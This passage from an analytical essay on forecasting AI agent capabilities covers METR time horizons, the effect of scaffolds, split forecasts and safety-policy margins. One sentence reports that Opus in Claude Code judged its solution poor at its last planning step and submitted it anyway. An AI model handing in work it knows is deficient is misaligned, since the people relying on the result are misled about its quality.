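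The missing cost matters most to a buyer. If every project had used its full $150 limit, each accepted project would have cost $150 ÷ 0.158, or about $950, which is more than the $633 freelancers charged on average. CAIS set the limit high enough that most projects wouldn't reach it, so the true figure is lower, but we can't tell from the record whether it is below $633.

The most valuable addition for tracking progress would be a result for an older model run with the July tools, critic and budget. Claude Opus 4.6 held the previous record of 4.17%, but in a different scaffold, Claude Cowork. Running Opus 4.6 in the July setup would show how much of the rise to 15.8% came from the new model.

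## How should a forecast count gains that do not come from the model?

Few benchmarks include runs of older models in newer setups, so most forecasts extend a single published series and depend on its makers' choices about scaffolds. The best-known series is METR's, which tracks the length of tasks that AI agents can complete.

### From human hours to a trend line

In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) describe METR's method, which uses 170 tasks, mostly in software and machine learning. One of the shortest, identifying which of four files is a shell script, takes a person about three seconds. One of the longer ones, speeding up a program that tests financial trades, takes eight hours. To estimate these times, METR had skilled professionals do the tasks and took the geometric mean of the times for their successful attempts. For 21 tasks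 it used researchers' estimates instead.

Each agent then attempts every task several times, and METR fits a logistic curve to its successes and failures:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp[−β(ln h − ln t)])

Here t is the time a human takes to do the task, and β sets how fast the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The formula gives a 50% chance of success when t = h, so h is the time horizon.

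METR also reports the task length at which the curve gives an 80% chance of success, which Kwa and colleagues found to be four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon. If it is five times shorter, β is ln 4 ÷ ln 5, or about 0.86. An agent with a two-hour 50% horizon would then succeed on about 36% of four-hour tasks and 12% of 20-hour tasks. These percentages combine uncertainty about which tasks the agent can do with variation between attempts at the same task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

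Kwa and colleagues plotted each model's horizon against its release date and found that horizons doubled every 207 days from 2019 to early 2025.

For each new model, METR tries scaffolds such as ReAct, Claude Code and Codex on a small development set of tasks, picks one and fixes technical faults. It then runs the larger test set, six times per task. Keeping the two sets separate prevents METR from choosing a scaffold because it happened to do well on the test. The resulting series falls between a fixed-scaffold series and a best-system series, because the scaffold can change with the model but METR tries only a few. Starace notes that in the original study, tuning scaffolds for two of the models took two to three engineer-weeks, the other models got less tuning, and the horizons were treated as lower bounds.

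The choice of tasks seems to matter more than the choice of scaffold. In January 2026, METR (2026) expanded its suite to 228 tasks and switched evaluation software. The estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, mainly because of the new tasks. Over three years, the horizon grows about 100-fold at the old rate and about 330-fold at the new one. The software change had smaller effects. On the original tasks, GPT-4o's horizon fell from 9.2 minutes to 6.0 and o3's from 94 to 78, while Opus 4.5's hardly changed.

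### The task suite runs out

The expanded suite had only 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for just five of them. By May 2026, METR was warning that it couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. Its estimates were already imprecise in February, when it gave Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours.

METR's November 20, 2026 update, published in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that time horizons are doubling every 3.6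 months.

Progress looks weaker on tasks that call for judgment. METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful. A forecast based on the time horizon series therefore mainly covers work that a program can check.

The growth rate is more reliable than any single horizon. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalyzed the data while allowing for errors in the human task times. Doubling times changed by less than 10%, but a systematic error in the human task times could make every horizon 2.3 times longer or shorter.

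A tenfold gain in time horizon takes a larger increase in ability at some points on the scale than at others, though. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) estimates how difficult tasks of each length are for AI and finds that difficulty barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours. A scaffold that takes a weak model from 3 minutes to 30 could look like a huge advance while adding little ability.

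### Claude Code and Codex against METR's scaffolds

People who use commercial scaffolds often suspect that METR would get much better results with them. In February 2026, METR tested this with two models. It compared Opus 4.5 in Claude Code with an earlier run in the simple ReAct loop, and GPT-5 in Codex with GPT-5 in Triframe, METR's own scaffold. Before every action, Triframe has the model propose a strategy, then generate and rate several possible actions. It carries out only the highest-rated one.

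METR then compared the horizons by bootstrapping, which means redrawing the results at random many times and recalculating the horizons each time. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the draws, so the two were about even. Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5%, so METR's scaffold may have been better, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

The token budget probably didn't cause the result for Claude Code. METR first allowed Opus 8 million tokens per attempt, and its results in Claude Code hadn't clearly leveled off by then. When METR raised the limit to 32 million, the horizon barely changed. Companies design these scaffolds for users who check in and reply, but METR's tasks run without a user, and the transcripts suggest that this difference may have affected the results. GPT-5 in Codex sometimes ended by offering further help to a user who didn't exist. Opus in Claude Code once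 identified its solution as poor at the last step of its plan, but submitted it anyway.

The comparison also set a high bar for the commercial scaffolds. Preliminary runs had suggested that Opus did better in ReAct and GPT-5 did better in Triframe, so each commercial scaffold was compared with whichever of METR's two scaffolds seemed to work better for that model. That is the right way to test whether METR's published horizons are too low, but it doesn't show that scaffolds are interchangeable.

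METR had tried Claude Code or Codex with a few other models and seen no major improvement. Together, these tests are good evidence that switching to a commercial scaffold wouldn't greatly change METR's trend. But the bootstrap percentages show only how often one scaffold outperformed the other, so a moderate difference could still exist. METR also didn't test GPT-5-Codex, the version of the model made for Codex, though it doubts that using it would more than double the horizon. A doubling equals about four months of progress at the recent pace.

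The test did not cover teams of agents, specialist tools such as proof checkers, or work in which a person corrects the agent along the way. METR compared well-maintained scaffolds that had similar tools, and earlier comparisons of that kind also found small differences.

### A forecast for plain scaffolds and another for tuned ones

A forecaster can publish separate forecasts for two scaffolds instead of choosing one. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) did this in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified in their simple scaffold, which had two command shells and a file editor, and 62.2% in the best public scaffold known to use the same model.

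They first extended the trend in the best models' Elo ratings in a straight line over time. These ratings come from people comparing chatbots' answers side by side. They then used an S-shaped curve to convert the projected rating into a benchmark score. In tests on older data from six other benchmarks, the typical error for leading models was about 9.5 percentage points. They fitted the curve only to results from their own scaffold for the low forecast, and added the best results from public leaderboards for the high one.

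For January 2026, they forecast 54% on SWE-bench Verified with the plain scaffold and 87% with tuned ones. Both forecasts missed, in opposite directions:

| | Forecast for January 2026 | Nearest result |
|---|---|---|
| Plain scaffold | 54% | About 65%, early mini-SWE-agent, 2025 |
| Best available system | 87% | 80.8%, Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 |

The second result, an average over 25 trials, comes from Gringras and Salahshoor's *Frontier Lag* (2026). Half a year earlier, when GPT-5 came out, a comment in tdo's *tdko's Shortform* (2025) put the best score at about 75%.

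The high forecast was off by roughly six points, which is within the method's usual error, and Opus 5 had closed that gap by September, when it had reached 97%. The low forecast was already at least 11 points short before its target date. Mini-SWE-agent is a different plain scaffold from the one in the study, so its design may explain some of that miss. Extra tools do not explain it, because mini-SWE-agent has only a shell.

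Pimpale and colleagues had warned that their forecasts might be too conservative because they left out models trained to reason at length. That training may well explain the error, since it let models do by themselves some of what elaborate scaffolds had done. The forecasts put tuned scaffolds 33 points above plain ones, while the two results in the table differ by about 16. A forecaster who added a fixed allowance for better scaffolds to the plain-scaffold forecast would have been right about the total only by luck.

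The gap also depends on how much effort people have put into building scaffolds. On Cybench, a set of cybersecurity challenges, the two forecasts for January 2026 were only 11 points apart, at 55% and 66%. Pimpale and colleagues attribute this to people having put much less effort into scaffolds for Cybench. A small gap can therefore mean either that scaffolds don't help or that nobody has built a good one yet.

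### Published results describe older systems

Forecasters who collect data from academic papers face another delay. Gringras and Salahshoor found 18,574 papers published between January 2022 and April 2026 that evaluate language models. They used the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into a single scale, to compare the models in each paper with the best one available when the paper's researchers ran their tests.

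The median paper's models were 10.45 points behind, and that gap was growing by about four points a year. For comparison, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5 are 7.9 points apart.

This estimate is less reliable than the sample size suggests, because most papers don't report when the tests took place and Gringras and Salahshoor had to estimate the dates. For the 746 papers that report a date and include a model with an ECI score, the median gap was only 3.52 points. Researchers who report dates may also be more careful to test recent models, so the true figure could lie between the two estimates.

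Missing information about the setup is harder to correct for. Among papers on reasoning models, only 21% of the full texts say whether reasoning was on or off. About half of all abstracts draw conclusions about "AI" in general, although the papers tested particular models. A 2026 paper reporting a failure may describe a cheap 2024 model without tools, and plotting that result at 2026 would make progress look too slow. It's safer to date each point by the model's release and to leave out results with no scaffold named.

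Gringras and Salahshoor also illustrate how several weaknesses in a setup could compound. If nine settings each retain 90% of a system's ability, and the effects multiply, only 39% remains. The calculation works as a warning, but it can't be used to correct old scores, because the settings interact, as they acknowledge, and several of their example factors come from comparisons in which the model changed too.

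### Dividing 45 points between model and scaffold

Even with perfect data, a forecaster has to decide how much of a gain belongs to the model. Consider an agent that improved from 30% to 75% over a year in which both its model and its scaffold changed. Two extra runs complete the picture:

| | Old scaffold | New scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 30% | 40% |
| New model | 50% | 75% |

If we change the model first, it adds 20 points and the scaffold then adds 25. If we change the scaffold first, it adds 10 points and the model then adds 35. The model therefore accounts for 20 or 35 of the 45 points, depending on the order.

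Averaging over both orders gives the model 27.5 points and the scaffold 17.5. Game theorists call this average the Shapley value and use it to divide a joint profit among partners. It splits the interaction of 75 − 50 − 40 + 30 = 15 points equally, so the model gets 20 + 7.5 and the scaffold gets 10 + 7.5.

The split is fair in that it treats the model and the scaffold alike and the shares add up to 45 points. But no experiment could show that half of the interaction belongs to the model, and few practical questions call for the average. If someone wants to know what users would lose, the answer is 35 points without the new model and 25 without the new scaffold. These losses add up to 60 because each one includes the whole interaction.

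The work grows quickly with more factors. Separating the effects of the model, the scaffold and the computing budget takes eight runs instead of four, and each effect must be averaged over the six orders in which the three can be changed.

### Four forecasts from the same scores

Suppose a forecaster has only these four scores and wants to predict next year's. Adding the same number of points again would soon pass 100%, so it's better to use odds, the number of successes per failure. A score of 50% means odds of 1, and 75% means odds of 3. The four usual methods then give quite different answers:

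| Method | Odds next year | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Extend the fixed-scaffold series | 1 × 7/3 = 2.33 | 70% |
| Extend the best-system series | 3 × 7 = 21 | 95% |
| Model both parts and their interaction | 3 × 4.5 = 13.5 | 93% |
| Extend the fixed-scaffold series and add a margin | 2.33 × 3 = 7 | 88% |

Two years of scores are far too few for a real trend, but they are enough to show what each method assumes.

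The new model multiplied the odds of success by 7/3 in the old scaffold, so the first method multiplies them by 7/3 again and forecasts 70%. The best system already achieves 75%, so this is already wrong as a forecast of what AI will be able to do. The method is much better for predicting how fast models are improving, or how they compare, because changes in scaffolds can't distort the answer. It's also adequate when scaffolds hardly matter, as seems to be true of METR's tasks so far.

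Extending the best-system series forecasts what anyone will be able to do by a given date, which is the question most people care about. This works best with a long record to which many groups have contributed, like Koh and Magee's records for energy and information technology, but it treats every past gain as repeatable. Last year's sevenfold rise in the odds included the switch to a new scaffold, and the 95% forecast assumes another equally useful switch. The series may also include a rise in spending that can't continue at the same rate.

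A forecast over several years depends heavily on whether scaffold gains repeat. Suppose the horizon in a fixed scaffold doubles every four months, or grows eightfold a year. A new scaffold that doubles the horizon once brings every later milestone forward by four months. If new scaffolds instead double the horizon every year, total growth is 16-fold a year, and after three years the best system's horizon is eight times as long as the fixed-scaffold series implies. The two cases look identical after one year, but a forecaster can start to tell them apart by running one unchanged model in each year's best scaffold.

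The third method uses all four scores. The new model multiplied the odds by 7/3 in the old scaffold but by 4.5 in the new one. If developers keep the new scaffold and the next model multiplies the odds by 4.5 again, they rise to 13.5. This method is the most useful for conditional questions, such as what would happen if scaffolds kept improving while a government paused the training of new models. But it needs a complete set of runs for every generation, and it assumes that the next model will interact with the scaffold as the last one did. If the next model can do on its own what the scaffold does, the forecast will be too high. Starace cites Ndzomga's study of 33 scaffolds on eight benchmarks, in which predicted scores became less accurate when scaffolds changed, although the rank order stayed stable.

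Adding a margin takes the least data. In the example, the new scaffold tripled the new model's odds, so the forecaster triples the 70% forecast's odds and gets 88%. The third method gives the same answer if the next model gains no more in the new scaffold than in the old one. A margin suits a safety decision, where underestimating a system is worse than overestimating it. But the forecaster estimates the margin from existing scaffolds, and the gap between scaffolds can shrink quickly, as the SWE-bench Verified forecasts show. It could also grow without warning if someone invents a new kind of scaffold.

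A forecast of what AI will be able to do should give the most weight to the best-system series and use the repeated runs to determine how much of that series' past growth was a one-time gain.

None of the four methods protects against a wrong growth rate. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted that the longest measured horizon would be about 24 hours at the end of the year. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) explains that by March, the 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6 had made this look much too low. She raised her guess to over 100 hours. Her first forecast failed mainly because she had relied on the slower long-run trend, and the error did not involve any allowance for scaffolds. Longer forecasts are even more sensitive to the growth rate. METR points out that in one well-known model of AI timelines, changing a single assumption about how horizon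 growth speeds up can move the arrival of fully automated coding from 2028 to 2050.

### What safety rules ask for

Safety rules need margins because a developer tests a model once, while people keep building scaffolds for it afterwards. Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, developers should include a safety margin when they decide whether a risk is acceptable. The code gives no number for the margin, but it should allow for capabilities that improve after the assessment and for tests that failed to bring out everything the model could do. Under the code, developers should also test with scaffolds and tools equivalent to those they expect people to use.

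The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework called for tests with the best scaffolds available at the time. That guards against a weak test, but it doesn't by itself cover scaffolds people build later.

*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes a threshold in Anthropic's July 2026 policy that depends on the pace of progress. Anthropic meets it when overall capabilities progress at twice the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research, and AI automation of that research is a plausible cause. Cotra thinks Anthropic has already crossed it. Applying this threshold raises the same two measurement problems, though it is not a margin for future scaffolds. If AI agents speed up progress largely by designing better scaffolds, a fixed-scaffold series will miss the acceleration. The second condition also requires separating the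 effect of automation from the effects of inputs such as computing power, and these may well interact.

Suppose a rule applies once a model's horizon reaches 40 hours, and a developer releases a model measured at 25 hours. If better scaffolds double the horizon every year, the model will reach 40 hours about eight months later with no further training. A developer that retests every six months and can withdraw the model needs a margin that covers only six months of new scaffolds. If anyone can download the model, the developer can't withdraw it, so the margin would have to cover scaffolds built at any later date.

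Measurement error could matter more than the scaffolds. If human task times are off by as much as ErnestScribbler's analysis allows, the true horizon could be 2.3 times as long, or about 57 hours. The model would then have already passed the threshold when it was released.

### Seeing a threshold before the task measure moves

A margin protects against gradual gains, but a measure of completed work can also jump once a system meets some minimum requirement. The speed record for crossing the Atlantic, for example, jumped when aircraft gained enough range to cross it. If forecasters can identify the requirement, they can track progress toward it.

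Suppose a company will hand over eight-hour jobs without supervision once agents complete 80% of them, and the best agent's 80% horizon is now two hours. The company will hand over none of these jobs until the horizon quadruples, which will take eight months if it doubles every four. A scaffold that doubles the horizon would cut the wait to four months. If the measured horizon is wrong by a factor of 2.3, the date moves by almost five months either way, so the wait without a new scaffold could be anywhere from about three months to 13.

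That warning is useful only if the test tasks resemble the company's jobs. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares horizons extrapolated from METR's data with OpenAI's and Google's figures on how AI performs in their own research. For September 2026, the extrapolated 80% horizon was 26.7 hours. Naam calculates that this is 133 times OpenAI's internal estimate, which implies an estimate of about 12 minutes. Starting from 12 minutes, an eight-hour job is more than five doublings away, or 21 months at the same pace, and Naam finds that the internal figure is growing more slowly. The comparison isn't exact, because the 26.7 hours come from a general capability index rather than tests on METR's tasks. But a gap this large makes it risky to set a date from benchmark tasks alone.

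Some jobs require more reliability than time horizons can track. METR notes that certain jobs are worth automating only if agents succeed at least 98% of the time. To measure a 99% horizon, METR would need around 300 very different tasks for each range of task lengths, with far fewer than 1% of them broken. Even the 80% horizon is not an independent measurement, because it comes from the same two-parameter curve as the 50% horizon. For bookkeeping or payments, a forecaster would learn more by recording the error rate on the job itself for every promising system, not just the one in use.

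Cotra describes a threshold beyond which scaffolds might let agents make progress on projects of almost any length. Most projects that take months can be split into pieces, whereas debugging one failing test is hard to divide among several people. If agents could consistently complete 80-hour tasks, a scaffold might let some of them plan and assign the pieces while others did the work. A measure of completed year-long projects would then rise suddenly, even though the underlying horizon had grown at its usual rate.

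She doubts this will fully work, because splitting up a project requires understanding the whole. Planning a six-month project so precisely that workers need no wider context might itself be a two-month task. The computer-checked proofs from the fall of 2026 suggest that teams of agents can already manage very large projects when a program checks every piece, but most software and research projects have no such check.

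We can estimate a rough date here too. If "consistently" means 80% of the time, and the 80% horizon stays five times shorter than the 50% one, the 50% horizon has to reach 400 hours, ten times the work week reported for GPT-6 Astra. At 3.6 months per doubling, that would take about a year. Evaluators could test the planning step separately by having agents divide up a large project and giving each piece to a worker who sees nothing else. If the finished pieces fit together, agents may be closer to completing long projects than their record so far suggests.
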